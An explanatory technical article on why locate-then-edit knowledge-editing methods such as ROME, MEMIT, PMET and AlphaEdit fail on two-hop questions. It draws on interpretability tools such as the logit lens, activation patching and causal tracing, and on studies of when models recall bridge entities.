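# Why Locate-Then-Edit Weight Updates Fail on Multi-Hop Recall

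## Edited facts and questions that chain two facts

Knowledge editing means changing what a language model returns for a particular fact while leaving the rest of the model as it was. It is useful because facts go out of date and retraining a large model is expensive. One family of methods, called locate-then-edit, finds the layers that matter for recalling a fact and then computes a change to the weights (the learned numbers) in those layers. The best known are ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes a single layer, and MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in Transformers), which changes a range of layers and can insert many facts at once. Both do well on questions that ask for the edited fact directly, but much worse on questions where that fact is only one step toward the answer.

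*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024, later published at the machine-learning conference ICML) gives an example in which an editor changes the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford. Researchers usually choose false facts for these tests because the model can't have learned them in training. When asked for the capital city of Spain, the edited model answers Hartford. When asked for the capital city of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship, it still answers Madrid. The second question requires two facts, that Picasso was a citizen of Spain and that Spain's capital is now Hartford.

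### Tokens, layers and the hidden state

The models in these experiments are transformers, which read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at a given token after a given layer is called the hidden state. GPT-J, an open model from 2021 used in much of this research, has 6 billion parameters, 28 layers, and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

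Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, always from earlier ones to later ones. The MLP, or feed-forward part, works on each token separately. Both add their output to the hidden state that came in, so that for layer l

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l),

where a is the attention output and m the MLP output. After the last layer the model multiplies the hidden state by an output matrix, which gives a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and then converts the scores to probabilities.

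The subject token is the final token of the subject's name, and the last token is the final token of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. In "The capital of Spain is", the subject token is "Spain" and the last token is "is".

Editing methods treat the MLP as a memory. Its first matrix and a nonlinear function turn the hidden state into a vector called the key, and its second matrix, the output matrix, turns the key into another vector, called the value. The hypothesis behind locate-then-edit is that the key represents a subject, or a subject together with a relation, and the value carries information about the object. ROME and MEMIT change the output matrix so that the key for Spain produces a value that leads to Hartford.

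### First-hop and second-hop edits

Researchers write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Spain, capital, Madrid). An edit replaces o with a new object, o*, here Hartford. A two-hop question needs two triples, where the object of the first is the subject of the second. This shared entity is the bridge entity, which the question doesn't name. In the Picasso question, it is Spain. A model that answers such a question in one pass, without writing down the bridge entity, is doing latent recall.

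The same edit can sit at either end of a chain. A first-hop edit changes the fact that the question needs first, and a second-hop edit changes the fact that it needs second. Zhang and colleagues show both with Spain and Hartford:

| | Edit as the first hop | Edit as the second hop |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The mayor of the capital city of Spain is | The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is |
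| Chain after the edit | (Spain, capital, Hartford), then (Hartford, mayor, Arulampalam) | (Barcelona, country, Spain), then (Spain, capital, Hartford) |
| Bridge entity | Hartford; Madrid before the edit | Spain, before and after |
| Right answer after the edit | Arulampalam | Hartford |

The Picasso question has the second form. The mayor question contains the word "Spain", as a direct question about the capital does, and the model has to continue from a new bridge entity. The Barcelona question keeps the old bridge entity but doesn't mention "Spain", so the model has to produce it internally before it can use the edited fact. Accuracy after an edit differs sharply between the two forms.

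A model may answer a two-hop question wrongly because the edit did not take hold, because the edit damaged the other fact in the chain, or because the model failed to join two intact facts. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, separate these causes by also asking about each fact on its own. For example, they ask which country the tallest building in the world is in. If a first-hop edit makes the Eiffel Tower the tallest building, the right answer becomes France. If a second-hop edit moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain, the right answer becomes Spain. In each case they also ask for the edited fact in new words, to test whether the edit generalises, and for the unedited fact, to measure specificity, which is the share of related but unedited facts that an edit leaves unchanged.

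### MQuAKE

Most studies of this problem take their questions from the benchmark *MQuAKE* (Multi-hop Question Answering for Knowledge Editing, 2023), which links facts from the open database Wikidata into chains of two, three or four. According to *MQUAKE-REMASTERED* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025), an audit by a different team, the benchmark uses 37 hand-picked relations and the most common fifth of the entities, and GPT-3.5-turbo wrote three wordings of a question for each chain. *MQuAKE* also filtered the facts by whether GPT-J could recall them, so when GPT-J answers wrongly, the cause is less likely to be a fact it never knew. Other models may not know the same facts.

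Most of the benchmark is counterfactual. In each case, one or more facts in the chain get a new, false object of a type that suits the relation, and the correct answer is the object at the end of the altered chain. Many papers use a subset of 3,000 such cases, a thousand for each chain length. A smaller part of the benchmark, with 1,868 cases, covers facts that really changed over time. Because the counterfactual cases mix chain lengths and numbers of edits, an average over all of them is only a rough measure of how well a single edit works in a two-hop question. He and colleagues instead use selected two-hop cases, 240 in which the edited fact comes first and 359 in which it comes second.

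A case counts as correct if the model answers any one of the three wordings correctly. This is lenient because a model with a 10% chance on each wording would pass 27% of cases if the three tries were independent. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) therefore also reports accuracy per question. *PokeMQA* (2023) introduced a stricter score, hop-wise accuracy, which also requires every intermediate answer to be right. This score only works for systems that write out their intermediate answers, so it can't measure latent recall.

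There are two ways to put the question, and they test different things. Under direct answering, the model has to give the final answer straight away; He and colleagues put a context prompt before each question to encourage this. Under chain-of-thought prompting the model first writes its reasoning, for example that Picasso was a citizen of Spain and that the capital of Spain is Hartford. Once "Spain" is on the page, the second step is close to the direct question that the edit was made for. In the corrected version of September 2024, *MQuAKE* gives GPT-J 40.5% on the original questions before any edit. After ROME it gives the new answer in 7.4% of cases when answering directly and in 19.9% with chain of thought. (Later papers often repeat the figures of the first version, 43.4% before editing and 7.6% after ROME.)

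ROME's 7.4% under direct answering is probably not a success, because an unedited model scores about the same. Zhang and colleagues found that unedited GPT-J gave the *edited* answer in 7.7% of cases on the 3,000-case subset, presumably because many answers come from short lists, such as countries, and the model gets three tries. The comparison is rough, since the two papers may use different prompts. The 40.5% also matters because it shows that GPT-J fails most chained questions even with its original facts in place, and editing can hardly be expected to do better than that.

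Some of the failures come from flaws in the benchmark. Zhong and colleagues found that in 672 of the 3,000 cases, all three wordings of the question leave out part of the chain. One chain runs from the theologian Albert Mohler to his employer and then to the employer's religion, but the questions ask only which religion Mohler follows. If the edit had changed his employer, no method could pass that case by answering the question as worded. Such cases lower measured accuracy for every method, but they make up less than a quarter of the benchmark, too few to explain the gap between direct and chained questions.

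Their audit also found that some cases contradict each other. For example, one case makes the actor Kamal Haasan a US citizen, while another depends on his real citizenship. When all 3,000 cases are applied together, 998 conflict with another edit. There are no conflicts when cases are applied one at a time, so this fault matters for tests of mass editing but has little effect on experiments with one edit.

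### The logit lens and patching

Under direct answering, the bridge entity does not appear in the text, so researchers have to look for it in the hidden states. The simplest tool is the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix, normally used only on the final layer, to the hidden state of an earlier layer. The result is read as a probability distribution over words. If "Spain" ranks high in a middle layer at the last token of the Picasso question, the model has probably recalled the bridge entity by that layer. Zhang and colleagues plot these readings layer by layer, after rescaling each word's probability so that its lowest value across the layers becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. The rescaled curve shows the layer at which a word is most probable, but not how probable it is there. A word whose probability never exceeds one in a thousand still peaks at 1.

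Logit-lens readings are also less reliable in some places than in others, because training fits only the final hidden state to the output matrix. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) found that the lens is biased towards some words until the very end of GPT-Neo-2.7B, and that it fails to give plausible predictions for another open model, BLOOM. A bridge entity that doesn't appear in the readings may therefore still be present in a form that the output matrix can't read. Their tuned lens addresses these problems by learning a translation for each layer that brings its reading close to the model's final prediction. This has a drawback for chained questions, since the bridge entity is not the final prediction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, cites evidence that the tuned lens skips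 intermediate steps more than the logit lens does. With either lens, the model doesn't necessarily use a word that can be read from its hidden states. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, treats its logit-lens readings as a sign of what is decodable and not as direct causal evidence.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in a hidden state. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the first prompt and saves its hidden states, then runs it on the second and overwrites one state, at a chosen layer and token, with the saved one. If the output moves from Rome towards Paris, the saved state carried something that separates the two landmarks. Repeating this for every layer and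 token shows where the model carries that information. The same method could be applied to a two-hop question by replacing a hidden state from the Barcelona question with one from the same question about Lyon. A shift from Madrid to Paris would show that the state carried something that distinguishes the two questions, though it wouldn't settle whether that was already the answer or only the bridge entity, France.

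Copying a state from a run that gives the right answer into one that doesn't tests whether the state is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric. If two components both have to work, repairing only one does nothing, and if one can stand in for the other, damaging only one does little. They cite work in which backup components made up for about 70% of the lost effect. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction for non-experts, gives the rule that an unchanged output means the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. That rule is too strong in general, especially for chains, where the second step depends on the first.

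A late hidden state also reflects the computation of all earlier layers, so a successful patch at layer 20 doesn't mean that layer 20 stores the fact.

Localisation results depend on how the researcher corrupts the run. ROME's localisation step adds random noise to the subject and then restores hidden states one at a time. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, with slightly less noise the model can recover the right answer on its own. They also warn against measuring effects in probabilities, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the choice of corruption method and metric can change which parts of a model seem to matter. They tested models of up to 6 billion parameters, the size of GPT-J.

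## What a rank-one edit changes and which inputs trigger it

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues used a patching procedure they called causal tracing to decide where ROME should edit. They applied it mainly to GPT-2 XL, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers.

### Causal tracing

The procedure runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle".

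1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as it stands, and the researchers save every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens before the first layer. The model loses much of the information about which subject the prompt names, and "Seattle" becomes less probable.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but overwrite one hidden state, at one token and one layer, with its saved clean version. The rest of the computation then continues without interference.

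The difference between the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run and in the corrupted run is the indirect effect of that hidden state.

Meng and colleagues measured this effect at every token and layer for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew. The correct word had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run. Restoring a single hidden state at the subject token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of the drop. States at the last token in the final layers also had large effects, as expected, because the prediction comes directly from them. The pattern held when they drew the noise from a different distribution and when they also corrupted the token after the subject.

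They then restored the outputs of attention and of the MLPs separately, ten neighbouring layers at a time, because restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect. At the subject token, the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token, where its effect peaked around layer 32. They also restored a hidden state at the subject token while freezing the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept it. So the information in the low layers only becomes useful after the MLPs in the middle layers have processed it.

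Based on causal tracing experiments, "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" proposes that MLPs in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and add properties of that subject to the hidden state, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the last token. It also conjectures that any one of these MLPs could store any fact, so changing a single layer would be enough to edit one.

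The trace looks similar in GPT-J, though attention in the first layers plays a larger part. The relevant MLPs are also early in the model. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J's 28 layers by default, but disputes that tracing shows where an edit works best.

Some facts don't fit these averages. For the developer of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", not "Player". For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric it was "Mitsubishi", and for the place where Madame de Montesson died, GPT-2 XL seems to have relied mainly on "Madame". ROME always uses the final token of the name, so for subjects like these it may place the new fact at a token that mattered little for the old one.

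### Choosing the key and the value

ROME changes the output matrix W of one MLP. In GPT-J this matrix has 4,096 rows and 16,384 columns, so a key has 16,384 numbers and a value has 4,096. An edit needs a key k\* that stands for the subject and a value v\* that leads the model to the new object.

To get k\* for Spain, ROME has the model generate 50 passages of random text, each 2 to 10 tokens long. It adds "Spain" to the end of each passage, records the key at that token in the chosen layer, and averages the keys. Because the preceding text varies, k\* represents Spain in general rather than Spain after one particular phrase.

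The relation does not affect k\*, because the passages stop at the subject and a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. So k\* represents Spain, not the capital of Spain, and a prompt about Spain's currency will produce a similar key in the same layer. The edit then adds a similar vector to the hidden state as it would for a prompt about Spain's capital. The value confines the edit to capitals. It has to be a vector that later layers turn into "Hartford" when the prompt asks for a capital and that otherwise has little effect.

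ROME finds such a vector by gradient descent, which means adjusting it in small steps to reduce a loss. The weights stay fixed during this stage. ROME replaces the MLP's output at the subject token with an adjustable vector z and reduces

L(z) = −log P(Hartford | "The capital of Spain is") + KL(predictions with z ‖ original predictions, after "Spain is a"),

averaging the part about Hartford over versions of the prompt with random text in front. That part becomes smaller as Hartford becomes more probable. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and here it penalises any z that changes how the model continues "Spain is a". Its purpose is to keep Spain a country while its capital changes.

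Both parts of the loss use prompts that name Spain. Neither trains the model to go from Hartford to Hartford's mayor, or to use the new capital when the question only implies Spain. Only the "Spain is a" prompt protects other facts about Spain.

### The update formula

Once k\* and v\* are known, a formula gives the new matrix and no further training is needed. The formula treats W as a store of many key-value pairs. If the columns of a matrix K are the keys already in the store and the columns of V are their values, the assumption is that training has made W the best least-squares fit to them, the matrix that minimises ‖WK − V‖². This is an idealisation, but it turns the edit into a definite problem, which is to find a matrix Ŵ that fits the old pairs as closely as possible and also maps k\* exactly to v\*:

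minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk\* = v\*.

The solution takes four steps.

1. Write C for KKᵀ, which records how strongly the stored keys use each direction. Because W is the best fit without the new fact, WC = VKᵀ.
2. The constraint brings in a vector of Lagrange multipliers, Λ, and the best fit with the new fact satisfies ŴC = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ.
3. Subtracting the equation in step 1 from the one in step 2 leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ. Since C is symmetric, and assuming that it has an inverse, this gives Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ.
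4. Putting this into Ŵk\* = v\* gives Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

The denominator in step 4 is a single number, so Λ is the gap between the desired value and the current one, rescaled. Nobody knows the keys that a model has really stored, so ROME estimates C from the keys that occur when the model processes a sample of Wikipedia text. (He and colleagues print the same update, and also a compact version whose matrix dimensions do not match.)

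The edit is rank-one because the change to W is a column vector, Λ, times a row vector, (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ. It alters nearly all of the 67 million numbers in GPT-J's matrix, but the 20,480 entries of the two vectors determine the whole change. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this structure to identify which layers of a model were edited with ROME.

### Which inputs trigger the edit

The formula also gives the effect of the edit on any other input. If an input produces the key k in the edited layer, the MLP's output there changes by

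(Ŵ − W)k = (v\* − Wk\*) × (kᵀC⁻¹k\* / k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

The vector v\* − Wk\* is the full change that the edit makes for its own key. The ratio after it is a scalar that equals 1 when k = k\*. The edit therefore adds the same vector for every input, scaled by an amount that depends on the input's key. An input whose key has little in common with k\* receives almost none of it.

A made-up example with two-number keys shows the effect. Let C be the identity matrix, so it drops out of the formula, and let k\* = (1, 0). Let the MLP's output also have two numbers, one for Madrid and one for Hartford, and suppose the original matrix returns Madrid for keys along either axis, so its rows are (1, 1) and (0, 0). The edit sets the value for k\* to (0, 1), which is Hartford only, and the rows become (0, 1) and (1, 0).

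| Input | Key | Share of the change | Madrid, Hartford before | Madrid, Hartford after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt used for the edit | (1, 0) | 100% | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Paraphrase | (0.8, 0.6) | 80% | 1.4, 0 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| Input with a different key | (0.1, 0.995) | 10% | 1.095, 0 | 0.995, 0.1 |

For the paraphrase, Hartford scores slightly higher than Madrid. For the key (0.1, 0.995), Madrid still scores much higher, because the edit didn't change how the matrix acts on the direction orthogonal to k\*. A real model has many more layers after the edited one, so the share of k\* a key needs before the answer changes could be higher or lower than in this example.

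When C is not the identity, keys that are equally similar to k\* by angle can receive different amounts of the change. Suppose k\* = (1, 1) and ordinary text uses the first direction much more strongly than the second, so that C is diagonal with entries 9 and 1. The keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at the same angle to k\*, but (1, 0) receives 10% of the change and (0, 1) receives 90%. Dividing by C reduces the weight of directions that ordinary text uses heavily, so the edit depends more on what is distinctive about the subject. This helps with specificity, since the keys for Spain and France probably have much in common and an edit about Spain should affect only Spain.

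The balance works well on direct questions. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of false facts that includes paraphrases of each edited prompt and prompts about similar subjects that should keep their old answers. They tested 2,000 edits on GPT-J. After ROME, the new object was more probable than the old one for 99.9% of the edited prompts and 99.1% of the paraphrases. For the similar subjects, the model still preferred the true object 78.9% of the time, compared with 83.0% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did nearly as well on paraphrases, at 96.6%, but the model then preferred the true object for only 10.3% of the prompts about similar subjects. In tests on GPT-2 XL, edits also did worse when they took their key from a token before or after the subject token.

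These scores only compare the probabilities of two objects, so they don't show that the model would write the new one. Every prompt also names its subject. The specificity prompts ask about other subjects with the same relation, such as the capital of France, so they don't test whether the edit changed other facts about Spain.

Edits also work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. This follows from the formula because the subject is the Space Needle in the first sentence and Seattle in the second, and the two names produce different keys.

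The same reasoning applies to chained questions. The question about the mayor of Spain's capital names Spain, so the edited layer receives a key close to k\* and adds most of the change. The Barcelona question doesn't name Spain, so the keys at layer 6 come from "Barcelona", "located" and the other words in the prompt, and the editing procedure does nothing to make any of them resemble k\*. The edit could still take effect if, by that layer, the model had already identified the country as Spain and represented it somewhere in a similar form, which depends on where and when the model recalls the bridge entity.

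### How similar the keys of paraphrases are

Even when a prompt names the subject, its key is not exactly k\*, because the words before the subject affect the hidden state. He and colleagues measured this effect in GPT-J on the first 500 cases of *MQuAKE*. For every layer from 5 to 25, they recorded the key at the subject token for the original editing prompt and for a rephrased version. They then calculated the cosine similarity of the two keys, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

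The average similarity declined steadily from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25. The success of edits on rephrased prompts fell similarly as He and colleagues moved the edit to deeper layers, and they suggest that the diverging keys are part of the cause. The formula supports this, since a less similar key generally receives less of the change. But the parallel declines are weak evidence of cause, because many other things also change with depth.

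A likely reason for the decline is that attention keeps adding information from earlier words to the subject token. In the first layers, the hidden state at "Spain" mostly reflects the name, but by layer 25 it may also reflect whether the preceding text was "The capital of" or "Which city is the seat of government in". If so, an early layer suits a method that needs the same key every time the name appears.

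A cosine similarity of 0.80 between two keys would mean 80% of the change only if C were a multiple of the identity and the keys were equally long, as in the first example above. With the real C, the share could be much higher or much lower. A baseline from unrelated subjects would also help, since 0.50 means little if the keys for Spain and the Space Needle score 0.40. Both prompts in each pair name the subject, which is the favourable case for ROME. A question that refers to Spain only through Barcelona has no Spain token whose key could be compared.

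### What MEMIT, PMET and AlphaEdit alter

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extended ROME to insert thousands of facts at once. The resulting method, MEMIT, edits the MLPs in layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, the range identified by the paper's traces. For each fact, it uses gradient descent to find a vector that, added to the hidden state at the subject token after layer 8, makes the model predict the new object. It then spreads this change over the six layers from the bottom up. Layer 3 contributes a sixth of the change, layer 4 a fifth of what is left, and so on until layer 8 supplies the remainder, so the shares are roughly equal. After editing each layer, MEMIT runs the model again to collect new keys. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026), which still treats MEMIT as the representative locate-then-edit method,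 explains that MEMIT does this because an edit to one MLP changes the input to every higher MLP.

Within each layer MEMIT stores all the new facts with one formula,

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹,

where Δ is the change to W, the columns of K₁ are the keys of the new facts, and the columns of R are the changes that their values need. C₀ has the role of C in ROME, multiplied by a constant that sets how much weight the old facts get. Where ROME requires the new fact to hold exactly, MEMIT balances new facts against old ones.

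For a single fact, with key k\* and needed change r, this simplifies to

Δ = r(C₀⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (1 + k\*ᵀC₀⁻¹k\*).

For a single fact, MEMIT's update to each layer is also a column vector times a row vector, and the row vector has the same direction as in ROME for the same layer and key. The change for another key k, relative to the change for k\*, is again kᵀC₀⁻¹k\* / k\*ᵀC₀⁻¹k\*. MEMIT repeats this ROME-like edit in six neighbouring layers, each with its own key for Spain. An input that doesn't produce a key like Spain's in any of those layers still receives little of the change. When a batch contains many facts, an input receives a mixture of the changes for all the subjects that its key resembles.

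In *PMET* (Precise Model Editing in a Transformer), Li, Li and colleagues (2023) object that MEMIT's target for the MLP is imprecise because it is a target for the whole hidden state after a layer, which also contains the attention output and everything from earlier layers. They therefore optimise two vectors at the subject token, one for the attention output and one for the MLP output, and use only the MLP vector to change the weights. They leave the attention weights alone because they believe that attention mostly extracts knowledge and stores little of it. Across 1,209 facts in GPT-J, the MLP states at the last token settled in a steady direction after about layer 15, while the attention states kept changing. This evidence is indirect because it relies on their hypothesis that similar vectors carry similar knowledge. A more direct test also favoured leaving the attention weights alone.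 Over 10,000 edits, updating them as well raised success on paraphrases slightly, from 92.8% to 93.5%, but lowered specificity from 71.4% to 68.6%.

PMET also gives each layer a larger share of the change by dividing by a square root, so layer 3 supplies 41% of the change, compared with 17% under MEMIT's rule. When MEMIT's even shares replaced these, success on paraphrases dropped to 78.4%, while specificity rose to 77.3%. The key is an average over random text followed by the subject, as in ROME, and the edited layers in GPT-J are again 3 to 8.

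MEMIT discourages changes to other facts but doesn't prevent them, and the damage accumulates when someone edits a model many times in succession. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) confines the edit to the null space of the stored keys, meaning the directions those keys hardly use. It collects keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, finds the directions in which those keys are close to zero, and builds a matrix P that removes everything else from a vector. Any change that has passed through P has almost no effect on the sampled keys. P doesn't depend on the new facts, so it needs computing only once, and Fang and colleagues describe the modification as one extra line of code in MEMIT.

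AlphaEdit's gain over MEMIT depends on the model. After 2,000 sequential edits to Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, AlphaEdit succeeded on 94.2% of CounterFact paraphrases and MEMIT on 64.7%. In GPT-J, under the same conditions, MEMIT reached 95.5%.

For a single edit, AlphaEdit's formula also simplifies to a column vector times a row vector. The share for another key becomes kᵀPk\* / k\*ᵀPk\*, with P replacing C⁻¹. By design, a key that lies entirely in the directions of the stored keys has a share of zero. If the chained Barcelona question produces only such keys in the edited layers, AlphaEdit should therefore leave its answer unchanged.

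| Method | Layers edited in GPT-J | Vector found by gradient descent | How it protects other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | One, by default layer 6 | MLP output | Best fit to sampled keys, with the new fact exact |
| MEMIT | 3 to 8 | Hidden state after layer 8 | Best fit to old and new facts together |
| PMET | 3 to 8 | Attention and MLP outputs, with only the MLP part written to the weights | As in MEMIT |
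| AlphaEdit | Those of the method it extends | As in the method it extends | Change confined to directions that stored keys hardly use |

The four methods differ in how they calculate the change and how widely they spread it, but each looks up the new fact with a key derived from the subject's name. Fang and colleagues describe this key as encoding the subject and the relation, while the MEMIT paper describes it as encoding the subject. The MEMIT description fits the procedure better because the text that produces the key ends at the subject. Under either description, the key comes from an input that contains the name.

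Li and colleagues list the result among PMET's limitations. They write that models edited with PMET or MEMIT cannot reason with the edited knowledge, and that good scores on the usual tests don't show that a model has absorbed a fact. They give an example of an edited model that contradicts itself about the British prime minister, but they did not measure how often this happens. They recommend testing later methods on benchmarks like *MQuAKE*.

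## How a model answers a two-hop question in one pass

Whether an edit to a fact about Spain can affect the Barcelona question depends on when the model computes "Spain", so researchers have tried to find the layer and token at which this bridge entity appears.

### Bridge entity first, answer later

Most later work starts from *Hopping Too Late*, in which Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They describe a three-stage pathway. In the early layers, the model resolves "the performer of Imagine" to John Lennon at the subject token, "Imagine". In the middle layers, attention carries information from there to the last token, "is". In the upper layers, the model recalls the spouse at the last token.

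They built 82,020 prompts of this kind from Wikidata and tested six open models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. A model can get such a question right without following the chain, for example by associating the song directly with Yoko Ono, so they removed every prompt that a model still answered correctly without the song's title or without the word "performer". For each model, they compared 172 to 656 questions that it answered correctly with 202 to 595 that it got wrong despite knowing both facts separately.

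To find the bridge entity they used Patchscopes, a method in which the model itself describes one of its hidden states:

1. Run the two-hop prompt and save the hidden state at one token and one layer.
2. Start a second prompt that consists of short descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and ends with a placeholder.
3. Overwrite the placeholder's hidden state with the saved one and let the model continue writing. If it writes about John Lennon, the saved state encoded him.

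They inserted the state at each layer of the second prompt in turn, sampled three continuations each time, and counted a success if any continuation named the right entity. The table gives the share of correctly answered questions for which this worked and the average layer at which it first did.

| Model | Layers | Bridge entity at subject token | Bridge entity at last token | Answer at last token |
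|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 56%, layer 8.9 | 41%, layer 15.3 | 73%, layer 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 49%, layer 7.7 | 34%, layer 18.2 | 71%, layer 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 46%, layer 8.9 | 37%, layer 14.3 | 74%, layer 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 63%, layer 27.1 | 46%, layer 35.2 | 86%, layer 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 75%, layer 5.4 | 75%, layer 11.4 | 80%, layer 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 73%, layer 5.0 | 66%, layer 12.2 | 77%, layer 13.5 |

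In every model, the bridge entity appears at the subject token about 4 to 9 layers before the answer appears at the last token. At the last token, however, the answer becomes readable earlier, on average, than the bridge entity does in LLaMA 2 13B and both LLaMA 3 models. Each average includes only the questions where the decoding worked, so the averages cover different questions and don't prove that the order was reversed in any particular one. But they do suggest that the bridge entity's name doesn't have to become readable at the last token before the answer can.

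To test whether information moves between the two tokens, Biran and colleagues blocked the last token from attending to the subject token over seven neighbouring layers and checked whether the answer changed. They also looked for the bridge entity at the last token in two ways. At least one of the three tests was positive in 78% to 97% of correctly answered questions. In the five smaller models, the first positive result came at layers 10 to 15 on average. The blocking test shows that the last token needs something from the subject token, but not whether that is the song, John Lennon or information about his wife.

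They also examined which part of a layer first makes the final answer the most probable word at the last token. In all six models, this was more often an MLP output than an attention output. In LLaMA 2 7B, for example, it was an MLP output for 33% of correctly answered questions and an attention output for 26%. On average, these MLPs were between 62% and 87% of the way up the model. MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J's 28 layers, which are all in the lowest third.

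### Feeding a late state into an early layer

If the second hop happens in the upper layers, it can only use facts stored in those layers. The early layers might hold facts about John Lennon, but they have already run by the time the model has identified him. Biran and colleagues suggest this is why a model can store both facts and still answer the question incorrectly.

Researchers tested this idea with back-patching. They saved a hidden state from a later layer, ran the same prompt again, and put the saved state into the same token at an earlier layer. The early layers then processed information that normally appears only after they have finished. The method requires no training, and the researcher doesn't need to know the bridge entity.

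| Model | Failed questions fixed at subject token | Failed questions fixed at last token |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 63% | 62% |

These figures are upper limits, because a question counted as fixed if any combination of a later and an earlier layer gave the right answer, and a model with 32 layers has 496 such combinations. Some of the successes may be luck, particularly where the answer comes from a short list such as countries. Counting how often the same 496 attempts produce some other specific answer would give an estimate of how many successes are luck. Biran and colleagues present back-patching as a way to analyse models, and expect chain-of-thought prompting to work far better for getting correct answers.

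The layers at which back-patching worked fit their explanation. In LLaMA 2 13B, patches at the last token succeeded mostly when they moved a state from an upper layer to a lower one, so that the lower layers could use a bridge entity the model had already found. But back-patching also gives the model more layers of processing, which could help even if the upper layers did hold the fact.

Timing explains only some of the failures. The bridge entity was readable at the subject token in 41% to 78% of the failed questions, not much less often than in successful ones. In four of the six models, it appeared in later layers when the model failed, most clearly in LLaMA 3 8B, where it appeared at layer 11.9 instead of 8.9. In LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it appeared slightly earlier in failed questions.

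### The last token in GPT-J

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-J, which Biran and colleagues did not. Before making any edits, they gave the model prompts to complete, using facts from *MQuAKE* that it could recall without examples. They applied the logit lens only to the last token.

In two-hop prompts, the bridge entity peaked at layers 15 to 17 and the answer at layers 21 to 24. When the prompt named the subject, as in "The capital of Spain is", "Spain" had no clear peak before the answer began to rise. The order of the two peaks is consistent with the staged account, but it doesn't show that the model uses the bridge entity.

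Their next experiment tests this by suppressing the bridge entity and watching the answer. At one layer, they compute the score that the output matrix gives to every word, lower the scores of the bridge entity's tokens to the minimum in the vocabulary, and leave the others alone. They then look for a small change Δh to the hidden state h that comes as close as possible to producing these new scores s\*, by minimising

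‖W_U(h + Δh) − s\*‖²,

where W_U is the output matrix. Words such as "Spain" and "Madrid" may have similar vectors in that matrix, so weakening one could directly weaken the other. To prevent this, they add a component in the direction of the answer, just large enough to keep the answer's probability at that layer unchanged. The model then continues to its final prediction.

Suppressing the bridge entity at layers 17 to 19 clearly lowered the probability of the answer. Suppressing a random unrelated word had no effect at any layer, and in single-hop prompts, suppressing the subject had no significant effect beyond the input layer. A plausible reason for the narrow range is that before layer 17 the model can still restore the bridge entity from earlier tokens, and after layer 19 it has already used it. Later work calls such a range the reading window. Zhang and colleagues set negative effects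 to zero in their plots, which hides any layers where suppression made the answer more probable.

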